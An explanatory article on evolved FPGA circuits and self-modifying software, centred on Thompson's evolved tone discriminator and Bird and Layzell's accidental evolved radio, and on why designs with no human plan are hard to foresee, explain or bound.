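# Evolved hardware and self-modifying software: why designs that develop without a human plan are hard to predict

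## Reconfigurable chips, evolutionary search and self-modifying programs

Evolvable hardware is electronic circuitry designed by an automatic search instead of by an engineer. A program generates many candidate circuits, tests them, discards most of them and varies the rest, repeating this for many rounds until it returns a circuit that passes the test. Self-modifying software changes its own code, sometimes including the code that makes the changes. In both cases people choose the goal and the test but not the parts, so engineers have no plan to consult when they want to predict what the system will do in a new situation.

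Work on evolved hardware dates from the early 1990s, and the difficulty of analysis was part of the proposal from the start. De Garis (1991) argued that evolutionary search could build systems whose dynamics were "(probably) too complicated to be analyzed", and expected that engineers would one day grow circuits inside special hardware, which he called Darwin Machines. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) reports that he and Tetsuya Higuchi set out evolvable hardware as a field in 1993.

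### A chip whose circuit is a string of bits

The field-programmable gate array (FPGA) made evolved hardware practical. Its owner can turn it into a different circuit at will. The chip contains a grid of small logic cells with wires between them, and bits in its memory determine what each cell computes and which wires connect to which.

A simple cell has two inputs and one output, each carrying a 0 or a 1. Two inputs can take four combinations, and the cell stores one bit for each. The inputs work as an address: they pick out one of the four stored bits, and that bit becomes the output. Lecture slides from the University of Washington, *Field Programmable Gate Arrays (FPGAs)*, draw the cell as a four-to-one selector fed by one-bit memories. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to fill the four bits, and between them, as AMD's *LUT2* (2026) confirms for the chipmaker's own version of the cell,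 they give every logical function of two inputs. Three of the sixteen look like this:

| Inputs | Stored bits for AND | Stored bits for OR | Stored bits for exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The truth tables for OR and exclusive-or differ only in the last bit. Flipping that bit changes a cell that is on when at least one input is on into one that is on only when exactly one input is on.

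A chip's bitstream is the string of all such bits, including those that set the wiring. It loads when the power comes on and, according to AMD's *7 Series FPGAs Configuration User Guide* (2023), "defines the FPGA's functionality". The longest bitstream in the 7 Series has 447,337,216 bits. Engineers normally describe the circuit in a hardware description language, a programming language for circuits, and software translates the description into cell contents, assigns each cell a place, chooses the wires and produces the bitstream.

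An evolutionary search can skip all of that and alter the bits directly if the experimenter knows what each bit controls. Early researchers relied on the Xilinx XC6200 series, for which Xilinx published this information. According to Whitley and colleagues, this line of experiment stopped after Xilinx discontinued the series and manufacturers moved to undocumented and encrypted formats for reasons of cost and security. It became possible again after outsiders reverse-engineered the format of another chip, the Lattice iCE40.

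### The genetic algorithm

The usual search method is the genetic algorithm, which is loosely modelled on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidates, each encoded as a genotype, which for a circuit is typically a string of configuration bits. In *On Evolvable Hardware*, Gordon and Bentley stress the separation between this string, which the algorithm copies and alters, and the resulting circuit, which is tested.

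One experiment by Whitley and colleagues shows the whole loop. They wanted a circuit whose output voltage would swing as widely and as often as possible. Their computer first tried random strings until it found one with any measurable effect, and built a population of 50 from it. It loaded each string onto an iCE40 chip, where the string became a working circuit, and a microcontroller took 500 successive readings of the output. The fitness function, the rule that turns measured behaviour into a score, was the average jump between neighbouring readings:

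fitness = (|x₁ − x₂| + |x₂ − x₃| + |x₃ − x₄| + …) / 500

A flat output scores zero. Whitley and colleagues then used tournament selection, in which the algorithm draws a few candidates at random and makes the highest scorer a parent. Crossover exchanges stretches of bits between two parents, and mutation flips a few bits at random. The offspring make up the next generation, which then goes onto the chip. The experiment ran for 100 generations.

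Nothing in this loop refers to how a circuit works. This matches Gordon and Bentley's recommendation that a search meant to do the designing should treat a circuit as a black box and judge it by what it does.

The rate of mutation matters a good deal. If it is too low, the search stalls at the first decent design, and if it is too high, the population loses good designs as fast as it finds them. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995), in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, take the limit from theoretical biology. For a genotype of l bits, the highest sustainable rate per bit is

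m = ln(σ) / l

where σ is the factor by which selection favours the best string over the average of the others. With σ between 2 and 20, this comes to between 0.7 and 3 flipped bits per string, however long the string is. Each generation therefore stays close to its parents, and a finished design is an accumulation of small changes to its ancestors.

Small changes to a design can produce sudden jumps in performance. In the voltage experiment, the best score rose slowly for long stretches and then jumped. Whitley and colleagues attribute this pattern to the wiring, because a group of cells can be well developed but disconnected from the output until one new connection links them to it.

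### Testing on a chip or in simulation

Researchers call the search intrinsic evolution when each candidate runs on a physical chip, as it did there, and extrinsic evolution when each candidate runs in a simulation. Thompson and colleagues credit de Garis with the word "intrinsic".

Simulation can be much faster. *Learning and evolution* (2023) uses a standard task for evolved logic, five-bit parity, in which a network of simple gates must tell whether the number of 1s among five inputs is odd or even. Five inputs have only 32 combinations, so a test can cover them all, and a budget of 100 million single tests is enough for about 3.1 million circuits. Whitley and colleagues needed about 3.5 seconds just to load one circuit onto their chip, so loading 3.1 million would take about four months.

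But simulation has this advantage only when it is crude. Thompson and colleagues point out that simulating the physics of the components in detail often takes too much computation to be practical, and that designs must then be tested on the real chip.

Whether a circuit evolves in simulation or on a real chip also determines what it can come to depend on. In simulation, it can depend only on what the simulator includes, so an engineer can follow how it works in the simulator's terms, although it may fail on real silicon wherever the model is wrong. A circuit that evolves on a chip can depend on anything that happens in the chip, including parasitic effects, which are electrical properties, such as stray capacitance, that the designer's model of a component leaves out. Thompson (1997) saw this as the attraction in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. He wanted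 the search to draw freely on the physical behaviour of the silicon, and saw little point in using a chip just to run an idealised model quickly.

### Design by decomposition, and search without it

Human engineers keep complicated systems predictable by dividing them into parts, limiting how the parts can affect one another, and working on one part at a time. They also build in layers. Transistors make up gates, gates make up adders and memories, and those make up processors. An engineer working on one layer can ignore most of what happens in the layer below.

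A digital designer treats a transistor as a switch that is either on or off, but a real transistor passes through intermediate voltages as it changes state. As Thompson and colleagues explain, the model is false if anything it omits influences the circuit's final behaviour. An ordinary digital circuit uses a clock to prevent this, making each part wait for a tick, by which time the others have settled. For the same reason, a feedback loop, in which a component's output returns to its own input, may act only at set moments. These design rules restrict the circuit to behaviour that the engineers' model can describe.

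An evolutionary search does not have to follow the usual design rules, because it needs only a score for each circuit, not a model of it. The experimenter may still impose the rules (constrained evolution) or drop them (unconstrained evolution). Unconstrained evolution does not require a clock or separate modules, and it allows free-running feedback. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes components that need not stay within set ranges, keep time with each other or play any particular role, and compares the process to tinkering. Unconstrained evolution can also take place in simulation. Thompson and colleagues simulated a network of 100 fast gates, in which any gate could feed any other, to see whether it could evolve to oscillate slowly without a slow clock.

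The rules are worth dropping because they exclude many circuits, some of which need very little hardware. Thompson and colleagues evolved a controller that kept a real robot away from walls. It took echoes directly from two sonars and drove two motors, using only 32 bits of memory and a few flip-flops (one-bit stores) for processing. They attribute its small size to evolving it on real hardware and letting the search settle many of the timing constraints.

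Evolved designs may still have modules. Thompson and colleagues cite an argument from biology that evolution works better when a mutation can affect one trait without changing the others. But a trait is something the circuit does, and it may be a property of the whole circuit. So any modules in an evolved design need not be pieces that an engineer could cut out and study.

### Programs that change themselves

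With software, it matters which part of the program changes. Most current AI systems are neural networks, in which a fixed program multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called weights, and combines the results through many layers. Training adjusts the weights but leaves the sequence of operations as the programmers wrote it. A separate program, the optimiser, calculates each adjustment by a fixed rule. A program that edits its own code can change the operations too, for example by adding a step, deleting a safety check, or rewriting the routine that proposes and tests the next edit.

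Many recent systems change the code around a fixed neural network. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, evolves the code of programming agents that use a language model with frozen weights. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) contrasts such systems with a newer method, in which the language model writes the change to its own weights without an optimiser. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that a model with 27 billion weights became 6.6 points more accurate on 490 unseen problems after editing itself this way. On one of these problems, the unedited model had repeated one sentence 549 times and never answered.

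The division between editing code and adjusting weights is therefore less clear than it was. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) emphasises that an edit of this kind is explicit, so people can read, test and reverse it. That is an advantage over a long training run, but people still have to test the model to find out how a list of changed numbers affects its behaviour.

### Foreseeing, explaining and bounding

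People who call such systems unpredictable may be referring to any of three problems, and solving one may not solve the others.

Whitley and colleagues also evolved a circuit to emit pulses at a chosen frequency. Their microcontroller counted how often the voltage rose past 2 volts in one second, and the score grew as the count approached the target. The best final circuit rested at a high voltage and dipped at irregular intervals, so that each recovery counted as a pulse. In later runs the waveform was inverted. Both solutions satisfied the fitness function, and nobody could have told from it, before a run, which one would emerge. A simulated search will produce the same design again if it starts from the same random numbers, but the experimenter still has to run it once to find out what that design is.

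Explaining the design means saying how it works, and having the full bitstream is not enough to do that. Thompson had every configuration bit of his best-known circuit, a detector that tells two audio tones apart, but could not say what some of its cells contributed.

Bounding a design's behaviour means setting limits that hold outside the tests it has passed. The pulse circuit reached the maximum score, but when Whitley and colleagues kept measuring, its frequency strayed from the target by up to 100 Hz. Bounds do not always require an explanation. If a five-bit parity circuit has no feedback, testing all 32 input combinations shows what logic it computes, however strange its wiring. An explanation may also cover normal operation without giving limits for a hot day or a faulty power supply.

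Selection can also give a system a built-in tendency that no designer specified. One may call this an instinct, though the word implies no feeling or awareness. The pulse circuit's tendency to rest at a high voltage is a modest example. Whitley and colleagues asked for a number of pulses, and the voltage between pulses did not affect the score.

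## How a tone detector was evolved on a chip, and how far it could be explained

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex presented a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one. A genetic algorithm had found it by trying out configurations on a real chip, without the usual design rules. Thompson describes it as the first FPGA configuration produced by intrinsic evolution. Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022), in *Evolving hardware by direct bitstream manipulation of a modern FPGA*, call this the most famous experiment in the field. Over the next three years, Thompson and a colleague explained much of how the circuit worked.

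### The chip, the task and the missing clock

Thompson used a pre-release Xilinx XC6216, an FPGA with a 64 × 64 grid of cells, and restricted the search to a 10 × 10 corner. Each cell exchanges signals with its four neighbours. In each direction it can send either the result of its own logic function or a signal that arrived from another side, so a cell can compute and relay a signal at the same time.

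Eighteen bits configure each cell. Two bits for each of the four outputs select what the cell sends in that direction, and two bits for each of the three inputs to its logic function select which neighbour supplies the signal. The other four bits set the function itself. The hundred cells needed 1,800 bits, which Thompson joined row by row to form the genotype. He could safely load any string because all connections inside this chip run one way and no setting can join two outputs together.

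A string of 1,800 bits can take 2^1800 values, so the search space contained roughly 10^542 configurations.

The circuit's single input was a 1 kHz or 10 kHz square wave, a signal that switches back and forth between a high and a low voltage. Its single output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other. A circuit like this could decode binary data sent down a telephone line as two tones, though Thompson chose the task only as a first step towards signal processing.

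A circuit with a clock can easily tell the two tones apart. Davidson (1997), in *Creatures from primordial silicon*, explains that it usually does so by counting the clock's ticks between one peak of the wave and the next, since the low tone gives ten times as many as the high one. Thompson supplied no clock and ruled out external components such as a resistor and capacitor, whose known charging time could have served as a timer. The search could use only the chip's hundred cells, each of which passes a signal on in less than 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). One cycle of the 1 kHz wave lasts a millisecond, about 200,000 times longer. Even a chain through all hundred cells would delay a signal by at most half a microsecond, 1% of the time that the 10 kHz wave stays high in each cycle. Cells connected in a ring can make a clock, but Thompson told Davidson that a useful one would need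 far more than a hundred cells. Davidson reports that many people expected the experiment to fail.

### Scoring a circuit

The algorithm began with 50 random strings. In each generation it copied the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, so that the top string had on average twice as many offspring as the middle one. It applied single-point crossover with probability 0.7, then flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string, or about one bit in 667. Thompson chose that mutation rate partly from theory and partly by trial. It is near the top of the range of 0.7 to 3 bits per string given by the formula for the highest sustainable rate.

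To test a string, the computer reset the chip, to clear anything left over from the previous circuit, and loaded the new configuration. It then played ten tones of half a second each, five low and five high, with no gap between them and in an order that it reshuffled every time. During each tone an analogue integrator added up the output voltage. Its reading at the end, written i, was in effect a measure of the average voltage during that tone. The score, in the form that Thompson gives it, was

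fitness = 1/10 × | k₁ × (sum of i over the five 1 kHz tones) − k₂ × (sum of i over the five 10 kHz tones) |

with k₁ = 1/30730.746 and k₂ = 1/30527.973. A circuit scores well if its average output during one tone differs greatly from its average during the other. The vertical bars discard the sign of the difference, so either tone may be the one that drives the output high. Thompson allowed both on principle, since a search is more likely to succeed when there are more solutions to find.

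The two odd-looking constants correct for a measurement error. A plain wire from input to output is the easiest circuit to find by chance. It is useless and should score zero, because a square wave is high half the time at either pitch. But the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. The constants have to cancel that difference for a plain wire to score zero, and their ratio implies that the low tone gave a reading about 0.7% higher than the high tone. When Thompson set both constants to 1, circuits that copied their input received a small score from this error, and the search got stuck at this local optimum, a design that no small change improves.

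The averaging in the formula also mattered. Thompson's earlier attempts, which scored only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 1 and a 0, failed. Averaging rewards much smaller improvements, so a circuit whose output is high for 52% of one tone and 50% of the other already has a slight advantage that selection can build on.

### Five thousand generations

Each test used ten half-second tones and took five seconds. With 50 tests in each of 5,000 generations, the testing alone took about fourteen and a half days. Thompson says the whole run took two to three weeks, while he worked on another project. The run covered at most 250,000 configurations, about one in 10^536 of those possible.

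A search that samples so little of the space can succeed only if small changes can lead from one good design to another. Two random strings of 1,800 bits differ in about 900 places, but the population lost most of this variety before its scores began to rise. Harvey and Thompson (1996), in *Through the labyrinth evolution finds a way*, traced the population's path and found that its strings stayed similar to one another while moving far from where they started. They suggest that neutral mutations, which leave the score unchanged, may have been crucial. These mutations let a population drift through many equally good strings until one of them is a single bit flip away from a better one.

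An oscilloscope on the output pin recorded how the best circuit of each generation behaved.

| Generation | Output during the 1 kHz tone | Output during the 10 kHz tone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Steady 5 V | Steady 5 V |
| 220 | Copy of the input, blurred at the top | Copy of the input, blurred at the top |
| 650 | High, with occasional drops | Copy of the input |
| 1100 | Almost steady 5 V | Copy of the input |
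| 1400 | Mostly high, irregular | Mostly low, irregular |
| 2800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3500 | Steady 0 V | Steady 5 V |

The first winner ignored its input and scored slightly above zero because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output, as a plain wire would, which the constants were meant to penalise. But whenever the input was high, the output fluctuated just below its normal level, faster than the chip can switch between 0 and 1. A perfect copy would have scored zero, so any real advantage this circuit had must have come from the differences between its output and its input.

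By generation 1100 the circuit handled the low tone almost perfectly, but by generation 1400 the population had lost that neat behaviour and its output was much messier. The scoring formula suggests why. A copied square wave averages 2.5 volts, so a circuit that holds 5 volts for one tone and copies the other achieves only half the possible difference in average output. To score higher, a circuit had to lower its average output during the high tone, and one that did so could outscore the earlier circuit even if its output was messy.

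Thompson remarks that the traces from this middle period, especially those from generation 2550, would look absurd to a digital designer. He attributes this to the gates no longer doing logic. A gate's transistors amplify so strongly that its output normally goes to one extreme or the other, but only the usual design rules guarantee this. The algorithm was not bound by those rules, so it used whatever the transistors happened to do when connected in arbitrary ways.

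Between generations 2550 and 2800 the output reversed, from high for the low tone to high for the high tone. The score did not depend on the direction, so the change did not lower it. The photograph from generation 3500 shows the desired behaviour, though rare spikes persisted until about generation 4100. Thompson let the algorithm run for roughly another thousand generations, saw no further change, and chose the best circuit of generation 5000 as the final one. Its output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts with no delay that he could see.

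According to Davidson, further evolution turned the tone detector into a circuit that distinguished the spoken words "go" and "stop". The original experiment became difficult to repeat once the XC6200 series was no longer available. Whitley and colleagues were working on a new version in 2021, and a year later Fritzsch and colleagues reported one. They had mapped the old chip's layout onto a Lattice iCE40 and evolved a tone discriminator on it, using a set-up that could load more than 130 times as many configurations per second as earlier set-ups. Evolutionary search can therefore produce such a circuit on a different chip, although the new circuit need not work in the same way as the original.

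### Finding the cells that matter

Thompson drew a diagram of the final circuit from its 1,800 bits, and it showed a tangle of feedback paths with no recognisable modules. He began by tracing every path back from the output pin through wires and cells, and deleted everything that was not on one of these paths, since it could not affect the output. This removed about half of the cells and wires. He kept a cell's input even where, according to the cell's logic function, it should have had no effect, because nobody knows exactly how such cells behave inside free-running loops.

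A path on the diagram shows only that a cell could matter. To find out which cells did, Thompson forced cells' outputs to stay at 0 or 1, which he called clamping. A program picked a cell at random, clamped it to a random value and tested the circuit again. If performance fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell clamped and picked another. This built up the largest set of cells that could be held constant together without reducing performance.

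Clamping any one of certain cells in the top left corner did too little damage for even the program's longer tests to detect, but clamping all of them clearly worsened performance. Thompson therefore judged these cells by eye, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes after each new clamp for occasional spikes.

The working circuit that remained had 32 cells. Thompson suspected that evolution had favoured a small circuit, even though the score did not directly reward small size. He had found that populations in algorithms like this one tend to drift towards designs that mutation seldom harms, and a mutation is less likely to hit a working part when a circuit has fewer of them. If a circuit receives an average of 2.7 random flips and all hundred cells matter, the chance that no flip hits a cell that matters is roughly e^−2.7, or 7%. If only 32 cells matter, an average of 0.86 flips will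 hit them, and the chance rises to about e^−0.86, or 42%. Offspring of the smaller circuit would therefore be far more likely to work as well as their parent.

Popular accounts claim more about the circuit's small size than Thompson did. Davidson says the circuit used less than a tenth of the components a human designer would have needed. Thompson thought it reasonable to say that it took up much less silicon than a human design would, but added that a brilliant designer might always prove him wrong.

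He also tried tones other than the two used in the evolution, which were 1.042 and 10.416 kHz. At the laboratory temperature of the original run, the output stayed at 5 volts for tones above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for tones below 1.6 kHz. In between, it switched between the two voltages, spending more time at 0 volts as the frequency fell. Both test tones were well outside this uncertain range, so the circuit had a usable margin even though nobody had specified one.

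### The grey cells

Some of the cells that Thompson could not clamp without harming the circuit's performance were missing from the pruned diagram, because no chain of connections led from their logic functions to the output. He shaded these cells grey in his drawing, and they became the best-known feature of the circuit.

Clamping a grey cell in the top left corner did only slight damage, adding either stray pulses or a short delay before the output responded to a change of tone. Clamping one at the bottom right made the circuit's performance collapse, even though Thompson fixed only the result of the cell's own function, which no neighbour used, and left alone the two active connections that passed through the cell. He inferred that the grey cells affected their immediate neighbours by some route other than the signal wires, and named the shared power supply and electromagnetic coupling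 as possibilities.

Retellings have simplified this. Davidson counts 32 essential cells and five more with no logical purpose, and writes that the circuit stopped working when Thompson disconnected the five. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) gives a total of 37 cells and reports that the chip could no longer tell the tones apart when any one of the five was disabled. In Thompson's own account, the whole working circuit had 32 cells, and only the cell at the bottom right was vital. The difference matters because a cell that slightly disturbs the timing is much easier to explain than one that carries the signal by an unknown route.

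### Studying a circuit that has no plan

In 1997 Thompson told Davidson that he did not "have the faintest idea how it works". He guessed that the feedback loops made delayed and altered copies of the incoming signal, which interfered with the original in a way that depended on its pitch. To check this he needed to measure voltages inside the chip, but he could read only 0s and 1s from the FPGA. His colleague Paul Layzell was building a board on which they could measure the components with analogue instruments.

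By 1999 Thompson and Layzell had a much fuller account. An evolved circuit may not divide into parts with separate jobs, so they asked narrower questions than how it worked, ones a prospective user would want answered. The most important was whether the circuit might change its behaviour after working normally for a long time.

Thompson and Layzell also argued that watching the circuit at work would teach them little, because any circuit that satisfied the fitness function would look much the same from outside, whatever was happening within it. An analyst therefore has to disturb the circuit or look inside it, and they listed many ways to do so. One can feed the circuit unusual inputs, change its temperature or supply voltage, replace some of its parts, or bring an internal signal out to a pin, though doing that may alter what one wants to measure. One can also analyze mathematically any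 parts that are simple enough, simulate the whole circuit, or rebuild it from other components. Power consumption indicates activity, since this type of chip draws most of its power when voltages change, and a tuned radio receiver may pick up emissions from a busy region. An evolved design also has ancestors, and often close relatives in the same population, in which the mechanism may be easier to see.

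### Three parts, and a pulse that stops them

Thompson and Layzell first assumed, for the sake of argument, that every cell was an ordinary logic gate. This let them redraw the 32 cells as a logic diagram, which they divided into three parts, A, B and C. The diagram contained several free-running feedback loops, so they did not expect it to explain the circuit completely.

They still learned a good deal from it, because in many of the gates a single input can determine the output. If one input of an OR gate is 1, the output is 1 whatever the other input is. When a feedback loop runs through such a gate, a 1 on the outside input cuts the loop, because the returning signal no longer has any effect. In this circuit, a high input voltage set off a cascade of such cuts that broke every loop in parts A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, all the gates in those parts settled at fixed values and stayed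 there until the input went low again.

Part C was built around a selector, a gate that passes on one of two inputs. While part B was at rest, the selector passed on part C's own output, which came back to it unchanged after about 9 nanoseconds. Such a loop tends to hold its current value, so it acts as a one-bit memory. The output of the whole circuit came from this loop.

Because the output changed only when the input fell from high to low, Thompson and Layzell tried single pulses in place of continuous tones. In a 1 kHz square wave each high stretch lasts 500 microseconds, and in a 10 kHz wave it lasts 50. One short pulse sent the output high, and further short pulses left it there. One long pulse brought it back to low. The output settled into the correct state within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse, after a brief fluctuation that either died away or switched the output. The length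 of the low stretches had no effect, and 200 nanoseconds of low voltage on either side was enough to mark off a pulse. The circuit was therefore detecting pulse length, which nobody had selected for but which differed between the two test tones along with their frequency.

It was hard to see how the circuit measured the length of a pulse. Parts A and B were at rest after the first 20 nanoseconds, or for more than 99.9% of even a short pulse, and part C showed no activity either. Yet almost as soon as the pulse ended, the output depended on how long it had lasted.

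Thompson and Layzell doubted the result and checked it in several ways. Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They also brought internal signals out to a pin one at a time. Some of these probes upset the circuit or stopped it, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the detector was still telling long pulses from short ones. None showed any activity during a pulse. They thought very short spikes might be circulating but dying out before they reached the pin, so they designed a trap for them from two spare cells. It caught nothing in any of the loops.

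These findings rule out Thompson's guess of 1997, at least in any version that has copies of the signal circulating while the pulse lasts.

### Two copies that failed, and an ancestor

Thompson and Layzell simulated the circuit with a wide range of delays and stray capacitances, but the simulation never distinguished long pulses from short ones. The simulated gates did settle within a few tens of nanoseconds, which matched their measurements. The two then built the circuit from separate chips, making the gates out of selectors as the FPGA does and matching the relative delays. This version also failed, and it was just as inactive during a pulse.

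Both copies, the simulation and the circuit built from separate chips, reproduced the logic diagram and approximated the timing, but neither used the original piece of silicon. The evolved circuit must therefore have depended on some physical property of the FPGA that neither copy shared.

Thompson and Layzell found a clue by going back through the generations to the first circuit that responded to frequency at all. Its output stayed low during a pulse and then oscillated steadily at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate predecessor oscillated only at the slower rate, so the ability had appeared in a single step. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams but differed in details such as which neighbour supplied an input that a cell's function did not use. An unused input is by definition irrelevant in a digital design, but here a few changes of that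 sort separated a circuit that could not tell the tones apart from one that could.

With the ancestor as a guide, they found the same kind of double-natured oscillation inside part A of the final circuit, and could set out most of the mechanism in order:

1. While the input is high, the loops are cut and the gates stand still. Something in the chip changes slowly, and how far it changes depends on how long the pulse lasts.
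2. When the input falls, part A starts to oscillate. The slow change has altered its starting conditions, so its first 100 nanoseconds differ after a long pulse and a short one.
3. Parts B and C turn that difference into a steady high or low output.
4. Part C holds the result while the other parts go on oscillating, until the next pulse ends.

Thompson and Layzell understood steps 2 to 4 well enough to simulate how parts B and C produced the steady output. They could also explain the grey cells, which fine-tuned the timing of signals that passed through or beside them. Step 3 depends on the exact delays along the connections from part A to parts B and C, and every grey cell lay on or right next to those connections. When they varied the delays in their simulation, the effect resembled that of interfering with a grey cell on the chip.

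The first step remained unexplained. The two researchers had ruled out activity in the circuit, including circulating spikes and beats (the slow rhythm that appears when two fast oscillations differ slightly in frequency). They had also ruled out metastability, in which a circuit stays for a while between 0 and 1, and the gradual warming of the chip by its own current. Their best guess was that a parasitic capacitance somewhere in the chip slowly charged or discharged during the pulse, but they never located it.

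### A bound without a full explanation

Thompson and Layzell nevertheless concluded that the circuit was highly unlikely to run normally for a long time and then change its behaviour, which was the possibility that mattered most to them. Even a simple system with feedback can do this with no outside cause, and a five-second test has little chance of catching it. But in this circuit, the input forces the feedback loops into the same fixed state each time it goes high, which happens a thousand times a second with the low tone and ten thousand times with the high one. Each pulse wipes out any unusual pattern of activity before it can build up over hours or days.

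The argument is good, and it works without knowing what the slow physical effect is. But it depends on the input, because no reset would come while the line was quiet and stayed low, and the loops could run freely for that whole time.

The reset also protects only against trouble that arises from the circuit's own activity. Thompson and Layzell treated outside influences and ageing as a separate threat to long-term stability. They already knew that temperature shifted the frequencies at which the detector switched, and that the detector did worse on another chip of the same model. The slow effect that measures the pulse operates while the gates are not switching, so if ageing altered it, the circuit could still reset perfectly but misjudge the tones.

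## Evolved circuits that depend on their surroundings

Thompson's tone detector relied on an unidentified slow change inside its own chip. Other evolved circuits have relied on things outside them, including a measuring instrument, a soldering iron and the computers in the room. When a genetic algorithm tests candidates on physical hardware, each candidate gets a single score that reflects everything that affected the circuit during the test. The algorithm doesn't restrict which inputs a circuit can use, so if a mutation makes the circuit respond to an outside influence in a way that raises its score, selection tends to preserve that mutation.

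A circuit can evolve to depend on something in its surroundings only if that influence reaches the circuit and stays steady enough between tests for designs that use it to keep scoring well. Experimenters can easily miss conditions that never change during a run, because no test shows what the circuit would do without them.

In a simulation, the programmer must decide beforehand which stimuli each component responds to. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell argued in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that this makes it practically impossible for simulated evolution to produce a new kind of sensor. Evolution on physical components can produce one, and their example was a radio that nobody had set out to build.

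### Ten transistors and a radio

Layzell wanted a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit whose output swings steadily back and forth. Engineers normally set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Lower frequencies need larger capacitors, which are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell provided ten transistors and no capacitors.

Layzell ran the experiment on his own test bed, which he describes in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (1998) as a grid of about 1,500 electronic switches with sockets for plug-in boards that carry transistors or other parts. A computer sets the switches and can join the parts in any combination. He built the test bed partly so that he could probe almost any point of an evolved circuit.

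Transistors connected at random hardly ever oscillate. Layzell's preliminary runs, which rewarded only oscillation, gave selection almost nothing to work with, so he decided to reward any output signal, even noise. Bird and Layzell give the fitness function as

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|), if f is above 60 Hz

fitness = a, if f is 60 Hz or below

Here a is the average amplitude of the output and f is its average frequency over 20 readings taken 100 microseconds apart. f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among those readings, and k is a scaling constant. The last bracket is largest when the frequency is on target, and the ratio penalises a frequency that varies.

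The 60 Hz limit guarded against one outside signal that Layzell had foreseen, the hum from British mains electricity, which alternates at 50 Hz. Without the limit, a circuit that relayed this hum would have scored for its frequency.

Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, with a frequency within 1% of the target and an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell call these the first intrinsically evolved oscillators to reach their target frequency. Some other circuits scored highly, but on an oscilloscope they showed only a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts, with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby PCs instead of oscillating.

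No term in the fitness function distinguished a signal that the circuit generated from one that it received. The first term rewarded amplification from the start, whatever the circuit amplified. The frequency meter responded to any signal above 10 millivolts, so even a faint radio signal could earn a score for frequency. The 20 readings spanned only 2 milliseconds, which was too short for the fluctuations to affect the score much.

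A radio needs an aerial, and these circuits used the motherboard's copper tracks as one. The tracks led to an open switch, which had an impedance (resistance to alternating current) of at least 100 million ohms and so drew almost no current from the faint signal. Bird and Layzell found supporting evidence in many of the circuits that did not oscillate, where the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close and stayed up until the person moved away or made contact with earth.

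Layzell told Salon in *When machines breed* (2004) that he reacted with "a mixture of respect and humor". The circuit satisfied the formula, which was the only rule, though the article calls it a cheat.

Replacing the transistors in the ten genuine oscillators with others of the same type changed the frequency by as much as 30%. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance Bird and Layzell expected in the circuit did not oscillate. They suspected that the motherboard's switches contributed, since these are semiconductor devices with a little capacitance of their own. But a probe could reach only the terminals of a switch, so they could not observe part of the mechanism, even though the board was designed for analysis.

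### The oscilloscope, the soldering iron and the order of the switches

Layzell had already seen laboratory equipment become part of a circuit. In one of his first experiments on the motherboard, he evolved a NOT gate, whose output is high when its input is low and vice versa. After 2,500 generations the best circuit worked almost perfectly, even though it had no connection to the 0-volt line and so no obvious return path for the current. Layzell found that the current was returning through the 10-million-ohm resistance of the oscilloscope he was using to watch the output. When he unplugged the oscilloscope, the gate stopped working. The gate did work in a simulation that replaced the oscilloscope with an ordinary resistor, which confirmed the explanation.

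This gate did not depend on the particular transistors in it. Layzell swapped in other transistor boards and recorded almost the same scores, whereas a similar swap disrupted the oscillators. Knowing what one evolved circuit depends on is therefore little help in predicting what the next will depend on, even on the same equipment.

In another run, Layzell started from a poor NOT gate he had designed by hand. Over 470 generations its score tripled, from 32,000 to 97,000, while the circuit diagram stayed essentially the same. The improvement came mainly from the switches, which Layzell had put on the board to make connections. Each has a resistance of about 50 ohms, and current flows more easily through several resistors side by side than through one. The evolved design connected its single transistor to the 0-volt line by every spare path on that part of the board, which lowered the resistance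 between them.

Some of the later oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. The laboratory had good power supplies and extensive filtering, so Bird and Layzell concluded that the circuits were sensitive to tiny disturbances in their supply voltage. When the circuits were loaded onto the motherboard again, they worked whether the iron was on or off. But they then depended on the order in which the computer set the switches, and did not oscillate if that order differed from the original, even though every switch ended up in the same position.

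The researchers suspected that one particular sequence left an electric charge somewhere that the circuit needed to start. If so, even a complete record of the switch settings is not enough to predict what the circuit will do, because that also depends on how it reached them. An engineer copying the design from a diagram would have had no reason to reproduce the sequence.

### Warming, cooling and moving the tone detector

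Thompson's own measurements show that his detector depended on its surroundings much less than popular accounts suggest. Those accounts often present it as the extreme case. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, reports that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory. Layzell wrote that it failed on another chip or another area of the same chip, but that a little further evolution restored it.

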